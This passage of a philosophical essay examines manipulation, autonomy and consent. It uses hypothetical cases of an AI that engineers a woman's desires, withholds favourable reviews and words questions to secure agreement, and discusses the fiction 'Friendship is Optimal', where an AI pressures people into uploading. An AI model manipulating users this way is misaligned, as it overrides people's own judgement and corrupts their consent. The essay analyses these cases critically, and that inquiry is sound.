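Rejecting determinism isn't enough to escape the problem. De Marco and Cyr describe versions in which the victim has a small chance of fainting before deciding, yet seems no more responsible. Garnett points out that people who manipulate others rarely need more than a very high probability of success.

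### Accepting the result or finding a difference

McKenna distinguishes two compatibilist replies. A hard-liner accepts that the manipulated agent may be free and responsible, while a soft-liner argues that manipulation differs in some relevant way from ordinary causes. McKenna recommends the hard line whenever it is available, because an opponent can usually redesign the case to remove whatever difference the soft-liner finds. For example, if a soft-liner argues that Beth isn't responsible because the dean's hypnosis bypassed her ability to assess her own values, the opponent can bring up Ernie, who has always had this ability and always used it.

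McKenna also runs Pereboom's argument in reverse, starting from the fourth case. Plum there can feel remorse, gratitude and resentment, and he grew up as other people do, so someone undecided about determinism shouldn't be sure that he lacks responsibility. If Pereboom is right that neighbouring cases don't differ in whether Plum is responsible, that person shouldn't be sure about the first case either. Our reaction to the first case therefore can't settle the matter alone. This doesn't prove that a remote-controlled Plum is responsible, and McKenna grants that Pereboom's order has some force too.

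De Marco and Cyr report that hard-liners often mention new parents and religious converts, some of whom change radically in ways they don't foresee or control. People don't usually say a new father's devotion to his daughter isn't really his. On this view, Mara's sudden love of roses may be no more suspicious than his devotion.

Nobody was steering the new father, though, so does it matter that somebody was steering Mara? De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a kind woman who acquires a killer's values overnight because of an electromagnetic storm over her house, and then kills her neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible, it can't be because someone manipulated her. Suppose a similar storm had removed Mara's wish to write. Her friends might well say she was no longer herself, and Mele's test for compelled attitudes would give them some support, since the storm bypassed her judgement as thoroughly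 as the AI did. But nobody would have wronged her. The critic can therefore use Natalie's case to support premise (2), but needs another argument for the charge of disrespect.

Some philosophers who take the hard line about responsibility still think that manipulation makes people less autonomous or less free. John Martin Fischer suggests that when we say manipulated people aren't responsible, we are noticing that they aren't autonomous, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. Garnett allows that Ernie may be to blame for what he does, but denies that he is as free as other people. The objection to engineered preferences concerns autonomy, so it can hold even if McKenna is right about blame.

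Garnett thinks Ernie lacks independence from other people's wills. On this view, influencing someone doesn't subject them to your will if they could understand what you intend and how you mean to achieve it, and wouldn't reject it if they knew. Being subject to your will can't be the reason they wouldn't reject it, so the AI can't pass this test by engineering Mara's approval. A smoker who hires a hypnotist isn't subject to the hypnotist's will. But a believer who cares more about keeping her faith than about following the evidence is subject to the will of anyone who forces atheist arguments on her, however rational the arguments.

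Subjection increases with how strongly the person would reject the influence, how much the influence raises the probability of the intended result, and how specific that result is. Garnett uses the last two to distinguish education from indoctrination. Teachers at his imaginary Indoctrination High instil a fixed set of beliefs that their pupils will never question. Teachers at Enlightened College present what they teach as provisional and train their pupils to criticise it, so the teachers can't reliably predict what the pupils will believe. Both schools shape children, but Indoctrination High has far more control over the adults its pupils become.

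Mara's father is in a similar position to the teachers at Enlightened College. He hoped she would enjoy books, but she might easily have become an accountant who liked crosswords instead. The AI aimed at one particular change and made it almost certain. This account seems right to treat the difference between upbringing and engineering as one of degree, with parents who are determined to produce a concert pianist somewhere in between.

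Two consequences are harder to accept. An open mind protects people only from manipulators who can't predict how they will revise their attitudes. Diana doesn't need to make Ernie's attitudes rigid, because she can foresee how he will revise them. Similarly, an AI that could predict Mara well enough might leave her as open-minded as anyone from Enlightened College and still decide what she ends up wanting. The account also implies that the AI would have ruled Mara less if it had given her a hobby at random. Garnett accepts a similar implication in the case of a teacher who implants devices in pupils that generate random beliefs. On Garnett's view, the pupils are independent of the teacher's will, and irrationality ruins their lives.

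Garnett also discusses Gideon Yaffe's suggestion that manipulation, unlike natural causes, tracks its outcome. If the first adjustment hadn't made Mara a gardener, the AI would have made another, whereas the weather wouldn't have changed to make her a reader if the wet summer hadn't. This is a good answer to the claim that engineering merely replaces one outside cause with another. Ordinary causes would probably have affected a slightly different person differently, but the AI would have led almost any version of Mara to gardening.

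Other soft-line replies concern the causal process behind an action. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when another agent's direct manipulation is part of that process, the victim isn't exercising intentional agency at all. This is plausible when the neuroscientists produce Plum's every thought, but it doesn't obviously apply to Mara, who plans her own flower beds long after the AI has stopped interfering.

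### Creating a person and altering one

Diana created Ernie, whereas the AI altered a woman who already had a half-finished novel. Beings who never had any other desires help show how much this difference matters. Bales imagines AI systems that matter morally, are about as intelligent as humans, and come into existence wanting only to serve people. Serving makes them happy, and they could leave at any time but never want to. They have lost no earlier ambitions, yet Bales thinks that creating such servants would impair their autonomy.

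Bales gives two reasons. First, the servants' desires are derivative, since they want to vacuum only because some human wants a clean room. Second, their makers gave them these desires because it suited the makers, which would be objectionable whatever the servants desired. Bales suggests that an outside influence on someone's desires is illegitimate when it shows disrespect for that person's agency. Physical laws can't show disrespect, so they don't threaten anyone's autonomy in this way. A designer doesn't have to show disrespect either. A god who made people with their flourishing in mind, and left them substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it, might not impair their autonomy at all.

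Mara's love of roses isn't derivative, so Bales's first reason doesn't apply to her. Whether the second applies depends on why the AI chose gardening. If it chose gardening because gardeners are easier to satisfy than novelists, it shaped her to suit its own objective, much as the World State shaped the Deltas to suit its factories. If it thought gardening would be good for her, it looks more like the benevolent god. But the god had nobody to ask, whereas Mara already had a view about what would make her life good, and the AI overrode it.

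Altering an existing person can leave them worse off, but it is hard to say this about creating a willing servant, who would not otherwise have existed. Bales replies with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child would rather be alive. Bales borrows the philosopher Smolkin's explanation that we can wrong people by creating them without one of the central goods that flourishing requires, and that autonomy is one of these goods.

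If Bales is right, the wrong of engineering desires can't consist only in destroying what someone already cared about. But his argument assumes that a person's autonomy depends on their history and their relations with others, which Frankfurt would deny. It also relies on our being troubled by contented servants, and Steve Petersen, who defends creating them, is less troubled. He points out that people have bred labradors to enjoy fetching and that hardly anyone objects. Bales replies that labradors have plenty of desires of their own, and that they often want to keep fetching long after their owners want to stop.

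### True reports, chosen for their effect

An AI could steer Mara without rewiring anything. Suppose twenty readers report honestly on the draft of her novel, and eleven love it while nine find it dull. The AI thinks writing is making her miserable, so it sends her the nine bad reports, one at a time, on evenings when she is tired, and doesn't mention the other eleven. After two months she gives up the novel. The AI has told her nothing false and wishes her well.

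Most people would probably call it manipulation when an AI gives people what they want by shaping what they want. If it is, it wrongs people in a way that good parents and teachers can mostly avoid. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and under some of their definitions the AI isn't manipulating anyone.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. The AI's conduct fits this definition well, because Mara doesn't know about the other eleven reports and the AI exploits her tiredness. If the AI sent the reports at ten in the morning, after Mara had slept well, the definition would be harder to apply, because it isn't clear that trusting one's sources is a vulnerability.

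The bigger problem is that people can manipulate each other openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of Irving, who wants his friend Tonya to do one thing instead of another. He might nag her continually, or make it clear that he will sulk if she does what she wants. Tonya knows what Irving is doing, and that may be why it works. Similarly, if the AI told Mara that it would read her a bad review every evening until she gave up, it would be hiding nothing, but this would hardly be an improvement.

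On a second account, manipulation bypasses reason. This explains why hypnosis and subliminal adverts are objectionable, but the AI with the twenty readers doesn't seem to count as manipulative, because its plan depends on Mara's reasoning. She reads nine reports, infers that readers generally find the book dull, and sensibly stops. The plan might fail if she reasoned less well. A defender could say that the AI bypassed reason by choosing evenings when she was tired, but that again makes the objection depend on the time of day.

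According to Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account of manipulation is Robert Noggle's, which treats it as a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards. For example, Irving manipulates Tonya if he makes her more afraid than he thinks the situation warrants, but not if he honestly thinks she ought to be terrified. The account covers open as well as hidden manipulation, because a guilt trip can produce inappropriate guilt even when the victim recognises it as a guilt trip.

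On Noggle's account, whether the AI manipulates Mara depends on what it thinks of the beliefs it produces in her. If it knows she will conclude that most readers dislike the book, it has led her to believe something it knows is false, and so has manipulated her. But if it considers the eleven favourable readers incompetent and thinks that a discouraged Mara sees her talent accurately, then in its own view it is guiding her towards the right belief and the right feeling, so it isn't manipulating her. An AI with enough confidence in its own judgement could therefore hide any amount of evidence without counting as manipulative. This is an unwelcome result, because Mara most needs protection from confident and well-meaning agents.

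Klenk thinks that the trickery account fails in the most important cases, and proposes that manipulators are careless about whether their method of influence shows the other person what reasons there are. They choose the method because it works. A manipulator can still care a great deal about the victim's welfare, as this AI does. It sent the nine reports because they would make Mara stop. If it had wanted her to see the reasons for and against continuing, it would have sent all twenty.

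Of the four accounts, Klenk's gives the most convincing explanation of what is wrong with the selective AI, and it doesn't depend on whether Mara is tired or whether the AI is right about the novel. It also helps explain why her father's bedtime reading doesn't seem manipulative, since reading a good book to a child is a way of showing her what is good about books. But it may count too much influence as wrong. Garnett remarks that many people are happy for charities to play on their emotions, and that most of us would rather be enticed into bed than reasoned into it. A nurse who speaks softly to calm a frightened patient chooses her tone because it works. Klenk could say that some manipulation is harmless, or even welcome, but then calling something manipulation doesn't show that anyone has a complaint. It also seems to matter whether the person would object to the method if they knew about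 it, which is Garnett's test.

Mara probably would object. But on several theories of autonomy, her decision to stop writing might count as her own, because she reached it by sound reasoning from true reports. If so, the AI has wronged her without giving her a desire that isn't her own, and the critic again doesn't need premise (2).

### Manipulation by a system that may intend nothing

Noggle's account refers to what manipulators think, and Klenk's to why they choose their methods. A recommendation algorithm may not think or choose in the ordinary sense, but it can still affect people in ways that look manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a system that a company has trained to maximise engagement. The system might steer people into long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent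 so much time on them. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it.

Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They find problems with each and don't settle on a single definition.

A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so would increase its reward during training. One way to find such incentives is to diagram the system's decisions, the things they affect, and the reward. If a path runs from the decisions to the reward through a person's preferences, the system has an incentive to influence those preferences. An AI that earns reward when Mara is satisfied has such a path, since its messages affect what she wants, and what she wants affects how easy she is to satisfy. (A separate formal model of changing preferences can be used to determine when influencing the person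 is part of every best policy.) But an incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Nor is it necessary, because a language model can pick up manipulative ways of talking from novels and websites even if they don't increase its reward.

Carroll and colleagues' notion of intent is meant to work without any theory of machine minds. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They suggest testing this by checking whether the system adapts to preserve its influence when circumstances change. If bad reviews stopped discouraging Mara and the AI switched to praising her roses, that would be some evidence that it intended to get her into the garden. Yaffe thought this kind of tracking distinguished manipulators from natural causes. A system can do it without having anything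 like human thoughts, so the AI differs from the rain in a relevant way even if neither has a mind.

There is no agreement yet on how to measure intent in this sense, or on how much of it manipulation requires. But if manipulation required no intent, a system that was only trying actions at random might count as a manipulator after one unlucky message. Marcia Baron's view of human manipulators may offer a compromise. She thinks they needn't intend to manipulate, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it. That would describe an AI that pursues Mara's satisfaction by whatever means its training has favoured.

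An AI can easily influence people covertly, since few people understand how these systems work and even the designers can't fully explain them. It is less clear what Mara would have to know for the influence to count as open. She might know that an AI chooses which reports she sees, but not how it chooses or what its training rewarded. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer fits every context. They also argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This seems too simple, because it leaves out Irving's nagging, which Tonya doesn't welcome but isn't forced to obey.

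To judge harm, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and for a recommendation system that alternative isn't obvious. People might have seen random posts, used a competitor's system, or stayed off the platform. If we instead treated every significant change in a person as harmful, we would condemn a news service for informing its readers. Some researchers propose to ignore harm and count all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include software that chooses exercises to help students learn mathematics.

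A definition of manipulation that required harm would be particularly unhelpful in Mara's case. The AI's defenders say she is happier in the garden, so they would deny that the AI harmed her and therefore that it manipulated her. We could answer that overriding her judgement is itself a harm, but then we would need to show that the AI had wronged her before we could call its conduct manipulation.

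More recent work suggests that looking for manipulation may miss some of the danger. Koralus argues that even well-meant nudging by large AI systems could erode autonomy by shaping what whole populations think and leaving people less able to learn from each other's different choices. This would undermine one of Hayek's safeguards, the example of other people. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that the values of people who use AI to support their decisions can shift unconsciously, and that these shifts can be inauthentic even if those people remain autonomous in the rest of their lives.

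Suppose Mara uses an AI to edit her novel, and it is better at tightening plots than at judging odd sentences. After a year of accepting its suggestions, she cares more about plot than she used to, and she hasn't noticed the change. The AI had no plan to change her taste, and it might have been just as useful to her if her taste had stayed the same. Calling this manipulation would be a stretch, although she might be dismayed to learn how it happened. She may still have a complaint against the company that made the AI. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, however unpredictable the systems become. A company that knows about such an effect and does nothing can't claim it was an accident.

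## Consent in an environment the AI controls

In the version where Mara asked the AI to remove her wish to write, most theories of ownership agree that her new preference for the garden is her own. A company that wanted to respect people could therefore build an AI that changes people only after they consent. How well this rule would protect Mara depends on what counts as consent and on how much of her life the AI arranges before it asks.

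Consent lets one person do to another what would otherwise violate the other's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the consent requirement became dominant in medicine during the twentieth century, replacing a trust in doctors that often assumed "doctor knows best". *Informed Consent* asks why we should insist on consent even when doing so harms patients' health. The same question applies to Mara's AI, which may know better than she does what would make her content. If consent were only a way of finding out what is good for people, a well-informed AI could skip it. Anyone who thinks the AI must still ask has to hold that consent also protects Mara's right to decide about herself.

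Bioethicists often divide informed consent into elements. An encyclopedia article, *Informed Consent*, lists disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. For an AI that can change desires, four conditions are more useful.

1. The person has the capacity to make this decision.
2. They understand what they are authorising.
3. They agree voluntarily.
4. They can refuse, and can withdraw later if they change their mind.

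The fourth should be separate here because some changes are permanent and others remove the motive for withdrawing consent. Many writers would treat it as part of the third.

### An AI that must get a yes

"Friendship is Optimal" (2012) is a piece of *My Little Pony* fan fiction by the pseudonymous author Iceman. A programmer called Hanna builds an AI to run an online game and play its pony princess, Celestia. The AI's only drive is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It learns to upload human minds into the game, which destroys the original body, and eventually almost everyone has been uploaded. According to the story's page on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, Celestia must have a person's consent to upload them, but the consent needn't be informed. The person only has to say the right words, even if they don't understand them or aren't in a fit state to decide.

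After uploading, Celestia can alter a person's mind only if the person agrees in speech or writing and wants the alteration at a fundamental level. This rule is less strict than it sounds because uploading already includes some alterations. New arrivals move their pony bodies as if they had been doing so for years, and they find other ponies attractive.

Hanna's rule is cruder than anything in medical ethics, though perhaps not much cruder than some medical practice. *Informed Consent* cites American polls in which most physicians took informed consent to mean either a signed form or a disclosure. Celestia obtains informed consent in the first sense.

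**Capacity.** *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2008) explains that the law in many Western countries presumes adults can make their own medical decisions. The California Hospital Association's *Advanced Consent Issues Presentation* (2026) lists four criteria for capacity: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the expression of a choice. It notes that patients don't lack capacity just because they are depressed or disagree with their doctors, and that capacity can vary over time. A conscientious doctor who finds a patient confused at midnight will therefore come back in the morning, but an agent that controls the timing can choose to ask while the person is confused. Celestia serves Lars a single virtual beer and apparently injects a large dose of alcohol into his blood to make him easier to manipulate, after which he agrees to upload.

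Lars clearly fails this condition, but an AI could exploit timing without drugging anyone. At one in the morning, after a bad day with chapter nine, Mara might meet all four criteria and still give an answer she wouldn't give at breakfast. A threshold test of capacity can't detect this, because she is above the threshold at both times. It would help if Mara, not the AI, chose when to answer.

According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, consent requires a person to understand what they are authorising, as well as to be capable and willing. Lars doesn't learn until a month after uploading that Celestia could have altered him to enjoy being a pony. Celestia leaves things out and relies on the exact meaning of its words, but it rarely tells an outright lie.

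People often consent validly without taking in all the information, as when a patient throws away the leaflet and has the operation anyway. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that researchers must disclose information mainly to avoid illegitimate control over someone's decision, which is a form of fraud. What a researcher must disclose may therefore differ from what a volunteer must understand. On this account, Lars's ignorance is worse than the patient's because Celestia decided what Lars would know, whereas the patient was given the leaflet and ignored it.

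A hospital patient can also ask another doctor, or a cousin who had the same operation. If every source Mara consults passes through the AI, she can't check its account of the procedure against anything else, so she has little reason to trust even a complete and honest disclosure. To meet this condition, the AI would have to leave her at least one source that it doesn't control.

Hanna forbade Celestia to coerce people into uploading, but the definition of coercion she programmed allows Celestia to arrange circumstances in which they choose to upload. Celestia appeals to the loneliness of David, a student who has had no luck dating. Life outside the game also gets worse as people in essential jobs leave for it. Nobody has threatened Lars, but he complains that there is less and less to buy with his money.

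Bad alternatives don't always make a choice involuntary. Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill, and a dying woman can validly consent to a risky operation by a surgeon who didn't cause her illness, even if her only alternative is death. Rachel, a girl who runs away from an abusive mother to one of Celestia's centres, has better reasons for going than Lars does, though as a child she may lack the capacity to decide. The objection to Celestia is strongest where Celestia itself made the alternative worse. A less clear case, mentioned in TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, is the man Celestia leaves to die without medical help after he declines to upload. Celestia didn't make him ill but could easily have treated him, and whether it pressured him or was only unkind depends on whether it owed him treatment.

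Mara's AI could do something similar on a small scale. Suppose it has edited her chapters for a year and then becomes slow and vague, so her book goes badly and she grows miserable. When it offers to remove the wish behind her misery, she accepts gratefully. For her acceptance to be voluntary, the AI would at least have to keep the option of refusing as good as it was before the AI set out to get her consent.

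**Refusal and withdrawal.** Anyone can refuse Celestia, but it will ask again, and a yes said in anger or frustration counts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Mara will say yes on a given day. If the AI asks her every day for a year, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that she says yes at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. Her real answers wouldn't be independent, since she might become more stubborn or more tired. But if a single yes is permanent, repeated asking can still make an unlikely acceptance likely, so the power to refuse has to include the power to stop the AI from asking again.

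Nobody can withdraw after uploading, because the body is gone. People who want to die may ask Celestia, which agrees if it is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

Together, the consents in the story therefore fail all four conditions, though not every consent fails all four. The bare rule that a person must say the words before being uploaded still constrains the AI. The last man on Earth never agrees, so he dies a human being, even though the AI can persuade nearly everybody. One could also think that the consents were defective but the result was excellent. The essayist Gwern reports in *MLP* that readers divided rather evenly between calling the story a utopia and calling it a horrifying dystopia, and gives as typical the reaction that it would be hell but better than our world today.

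### Choosing the words that will work

When Lars hears that Celestia could have made him enjoy his new life, he admits that he would have refused at the start. The month has been terrible, so he asks why Celestia didn't arrange for him to conclude that he wanted the alteration. Celestia stares at him until he realises that it did. His request is sensible after such a month, and he even knows how he came to make it, but Celestia foresaw the request and chose the conditions that would lead to it.

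Predicting someone's answer doesn't by itself invalidate their consent. A woman who proposes to her boyfriend after four years may be quite sure he will say yes, and his consent is no less valid. The problem arises when someone uses a prediction to choose what the other person hears. Suppose that Mara's AI can accurately describe the same operation in two ways. It predicts that she is 95% likely to say yes if asked whether she would like to stop feeling guilty about the book, but only 5% likely if asked whether she would like the AI to remove her wish to write, so it asks the first question.

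When an answer depends on how the question is worded, whoever picks the wording has largely picked the answer. A defender of the AI can say that this is only skilled persuasion, since the AI has to use some wording and every good doctor learns how to put things. A surgeon who says only that "ninety per cent of patients survive", knowing it sounds better than "ten per cent die", hasn't lied. But Bromwich and Millum's worry is about control over the decision, and it seems to apply here even though both of the AI's questions are honest. On Klenk's account of manipulation, the AI's choice of question would count as manipulative too.

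The AI could instead ask both questions, and go ahead only if Mara says yes to both. Prediction is harmless under this test and can even help her, because an AI that can predict which description would make Mara refuse can begin with what she most needs to hear before she decides. Undecided people might never be able to consent under this test, since their answers always vary with the phrasing. That would be absurdly strict for a haircut, but when Mara may never want to reverse a change, an answer that varies with the phrasing is a good reason to wait.

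However, asking in several ways won't reveal whether the AI has arranged the circumstances to make agreement likely. By the end of his month, Lars would probably have said yes to any accurate description of the alteration. In cases like his, we have to ask whether the person would have agreed without the AI's weeks of preparation, and the AI may be the only one able to answer that reliably.

### Approval afterwards

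An AI can ask for consent before, during or after a change, and consent is easiest to obtain afterward. Once Celestia has altered Lars to enjoy his life, it can get his approval without effort, and Mara, among the roses, says she is glad.

Her approval is evidence that the change was good only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose we start by thinking it equally likely that the change was good or bad for her, and the AI's method leaves 99% of people approving in either case. Her approval then leaves the odds exactly even. If half of those it harmed had complained, her approval would have raised the odds to about two to one. A successful change of desire produces approval as part of its success, so an AI that cites the approval is citing its own work. (Users' ratings of conversations with an AI have a milder form of this weakness if the conversation has influenced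 the standards by which they rate it.)

Approval afterwards would also justify too much. If later approval made the first operation permissible, the AI could restore Mara's love of writing next week, because she would be glad of that too, and change her back the week after. John Rawls describes a related case in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which a psychological process could convert two people of sound mind to each other's religious or philosophical beliefs against their wishes. Rawls says that we may not put them through it, even though both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards.

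One reply is that people often rightly thank those who changed them. A man who has been sober for three years thanks the sister who nagged him into a clinic. A woman who hated her Latin lessons at twelve is grateful at thirty to the teacher who wouldn't let her drop them. In both cases, the change also affected the standards by which they judge it, but it would be strange to tell them their gratitude means nothing.

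Their gratitude means something because nobody could count on it. Plenty of former pupils still think Latin was a waste of time, and some people leave clinics angry and stay angry. Gerald Dworkin's "Paternalism" (1972) describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of the restrictions. Unlike a parent, the AI can't lose that wager if it also determines what Mara will think. The sober man usually has another reason to trust his approval. If he was like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, his sister's intervention supported a wish to stop that he already had.

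Approval can still count in favour of a change when nearly everyone gives it. Hardly anyone regrets learning to read, and the best explanation is that reading is useful and readers can notice its drawbacks, not that reading lessons make people think well of reading. We therefore need to know how a change produces approval, which we can't learn from the proportion of people who are satisfied.

Even informative approval comes too late to be permission. The sister may have been right to act when she did because her brother was in danger and could barely control his drinking. His thanks confirm that she judged well and may settle any complaint he had, but they didn't authorise her to put him in the car. Mara was in no danger and could have answered if the AI had asked her, so the AI doesn't have the sister's excuse.

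### Consent to becoming someone else

Suppose the AI asks Mara beforehand, at a time she chooses, in several fair wordings, and with an independent doctor present. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to think she may still be unable to decide in the usual way. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines that you can become a vampire. Your friends have already done it and love their new lives, but they tell you that no human can understand what it is like. Normally you would imagine each outcome and choose the one you expect to prefer. But you can't imagine being a vampire, and becoming one would change your preferences. Paul thinks ordinary decisions, such as whether to have a first child, can have the same structure.

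Uploading into a pony's body fits Paul's description well. Removing the wish to write fits it less well, because Mara has lost interest in things before and knows roughly how it feels. But she may still be unable to imagine picking up this manuscript after all those years and feeling little.

Valid consent can't require knowing what an experience will be like, because then nobody could consent to parenthood, and presumably some people do. To consent, Mara has to understand that the wish will go, that she probably won't want it back, and that the AI will choose what replaces it. An AI could tell her far more about this than a vampire could, because it decides which desires will change and by how much, which a midwife doesn't do for a new father.

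Other people's reports are less helpful than they seem. The AI could truthfully tell Mara that 9,900 of the 10,000 people who have had the operation are glad they did, but the operation itself may have produced their gladness, just as becoming a vampire may produce enthusiasm for being one. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Mara might not be curious about that, or might dislike the idea of no longer caring about her book. In either case, she could decline without making a mistake that the statistics could correct.

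### Ulysses and the half-changed

A person may consent or refuse while a change is still under way. In April 2026, New Mexico's Medical Psilocybin Advisory Board adopted *Psilocybin Informed Consent* (2026), a one-page policy for therapy with the psychedelic drug psilocybin. Before a session begins, the patient and facilitator must talk in person about altered states of consciousness and impaired decision-making, and address questions such as physical touch and the presence of other people. Written acknowledgement alone isn't enough. This timing makes sense if the patient's judgement may be worse during the session than before it.

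If the AI conditions Mara slowly, there is no clear point just before the change at which to ask for her consent, unless the AI announces its plan. By July, it has already partly changed her. If it then asks whether to continue, her agreement is suspect because the conditioning has been pushing her towards it. It seems right to give a partly changed person's refusal more weight than their agreement, since they refuse despite that pressure.

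Homer's Ulysses is an exception. He knows that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, but he wants to hear it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. His men are right to ignore him when he begs. The song pushes him to refuse the restraint, so his refusal is the suspect answer. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, known as Ulysses contracts. A woman with bipolar disorder might instruct her doctors, while she is well, to admit her to hospital during her next manic episode even if she objects.

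These commitments seem binding largely because the altered state is temporary. Ulysses gets down from the mast with the same aims he had before, and he can tell the crew whether they did what he wanted. A permanent change removes that check. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. In middle age he does ask. His wife may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man, but her husband has now had decades to think about property, and it isn't obvious that his judgment is impaired as Ulysses's was by the Sirens.

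Mara could use a commitment like this to let the AI change her, or to limit what it does. In the first case, she asks it to remove her wish and to ignore any protests as the wish fades. In the second, she makes it promise that after a year it will restore the wish for a week and ask her again. The second seems a sensible precaution, but after a year of contented gardening, Mara may beg the AI not to restore a wish she is glad to have lost. That would put the AI in the position of the Russian's wife.

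Ulysses also dealt with a different party at each stage. Circe warned him, the Sirens tempted him, and his crew held him to his word. A single AI that controls Mara's environment might fill all three roles. It would tell her what the change involves, bring it about, and decide whether her protest was a real change of mind or a symptom.

### The right to leave

If people can leave an environment, its legitimacy depends less on the consent they gave when they entered. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that contains the experience machine, ends with a theory of utopia that relies on this freedom to leave. Nozick doubts that one kind of life is best for everybody, so he proposes a framework in which people may found whatever communities they like and nobody may force a way of life on anyone else. Communities can be strict and even paternalistic, provided that their members join voluntarily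 and may leave. The framework also has room for what Nozick calls "missionary" utopians, who hope to bring the whole world into one community by persuasion alone, and Celestia would no doubt describe itself as one of them.

The right to leave protects unhappy members and disciplines whoever runs the community, since people will leave a badly run one. Nozick develops the point with a model in which you can create any world you imagine, and its inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine. He calls a world an east-berlin if some of its inhabitants aren't allowed to leave. The model also needs a rule that you can't imagine a world so that it follows from your description alone that its inhabitants most want to live there. Otherwise you could create devoted servants who are free to leave but don't want to.

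Real founders can't create people by describing them, so the restriction has no obvious counterpart in the actual communities of Nozick's framework. Nozick recognizes that some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, and that children need to learn what else the world contains. These are problems about information, and an outsider could help by telling people about the alternatives. But if an AI has removed a member's wish to leave, that information won't help.

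Mara still formally has the right to leave, since the gate is open and the AI would let her through. But the right no longer protects her, because she will never use it, and it no longer constrains the AI. A community might have no departures because it is excellent, or because it alters everyone who starts to consider leaving.

A natural repair is to extend the restriction on imaginary worlds to real ones, so that no community may tamper with its members' wish to leave. Nozick's own views make this hard to enforce against volunteers, because he thinks a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery, and someone who may sell their whole future can presumably give up one wish. If Mara agrees to the tampering when she joins, whether it is permissible depends on whether her agreement was valid, and she can't usefully reconsider it later. Greene's client in the white room, by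 contrast, heard the truth every ten years and could decide to leave.

According to TV Tropes, few people in Celestia's world tire of it over hundreds of millions of years, partly because they can have their boredom removed. Anyone who does want to die must convince Celestia that dying would satisfy their values. Celestia may change a person's values only with their consent, which Lars gave after a month that Celestia had arranged for him.

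## Freedom under a benevolent power

Celestia could leave everybody's values alone and still decide what each of them may do. It can delete the ponies' houses, and they go only where it lets them. Philosophers disagree about whether the ponies would be free if it never refused them anything. Some think freedom, as distinct from autonomy, requires only that nobody stops people from doing what they want. Others think it also requires that nobody would stop them if they wanted something else, or that nobody could stop them.

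### One door, every door, no doorkeeper

In *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, Pettit (2009) compares these views using the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin's image of a person's options as doors. Suppose Mara can spend Saturday in the garden (door A) or take a train to see an editor (door B).

1. For Thomas Hobbes, the door she pushes must be open.
2. For Berlin, both doors must be open, whichever one she pushes.
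3. For Pettit, both doors must be open, and there must be no doorkeeper who could close one at will and get away with it.

An AI could close off Mara's option of going out by locking the front gate, fining her for going, or hiding the editor's letter. Pettit also counts manipulating her into staying at home as interference.

Now suppose the AI has locked the gate, but Mara picks the garden and never finds out. On Hobbes's view, her choice was free. His opponent John Bramhall asked about a man deciding whether to play tennis when someone has secretly shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that the shut door is no impediment until the man has "a will to play". Berlin would say Mara's choice wasn't free. If the AI had left the gate unlocked but could have locked it at will, Berlin would call her free and Pettit would not.

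### The contented prisoner

Berlin objects that Hobbes's condition makes freedom too easy to get. Pettit calls this the self-adaptation argument and illustrates it with a prison.

1. Suppose that people are free in a choice as long as nobody hinders the option they want.
2. A prisoner wants to leave and his cell is locked, so he isn't free.
3. He comes to want to stay. The cell is still locked, but nobody is hindering what he wants.
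4. By the first step, he is now free.

He clearly could not free himself by changing his mind about prison, so the first step must be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, people who think of freedom as the absence of obstacles therefore tend to say that freedom requires that nobody prevent a person from doing whatever they *might* want to do.

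In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin applies the argument to engineered preferences. He imagines a tyrant, or an advertiser, who conditions people to lose their original wishes and embrace the form of life he has invented for them. If freedom were the ability to do what one wishes, he would have liberated them. Berlin grants that they will feel free, but thinks the tyrant has created "the very antithesis of political freedom."

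People can also do this to themselves. Stoics and other ascetics train themselves not to want what they can't have, which Berlin compares to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. He allows that self-denial may bring integrity or serenity. But he argues that someone who escapes an enemy by locking himself indoors, though freer than if he had been caught, is less free than if he had beaten the enemy.

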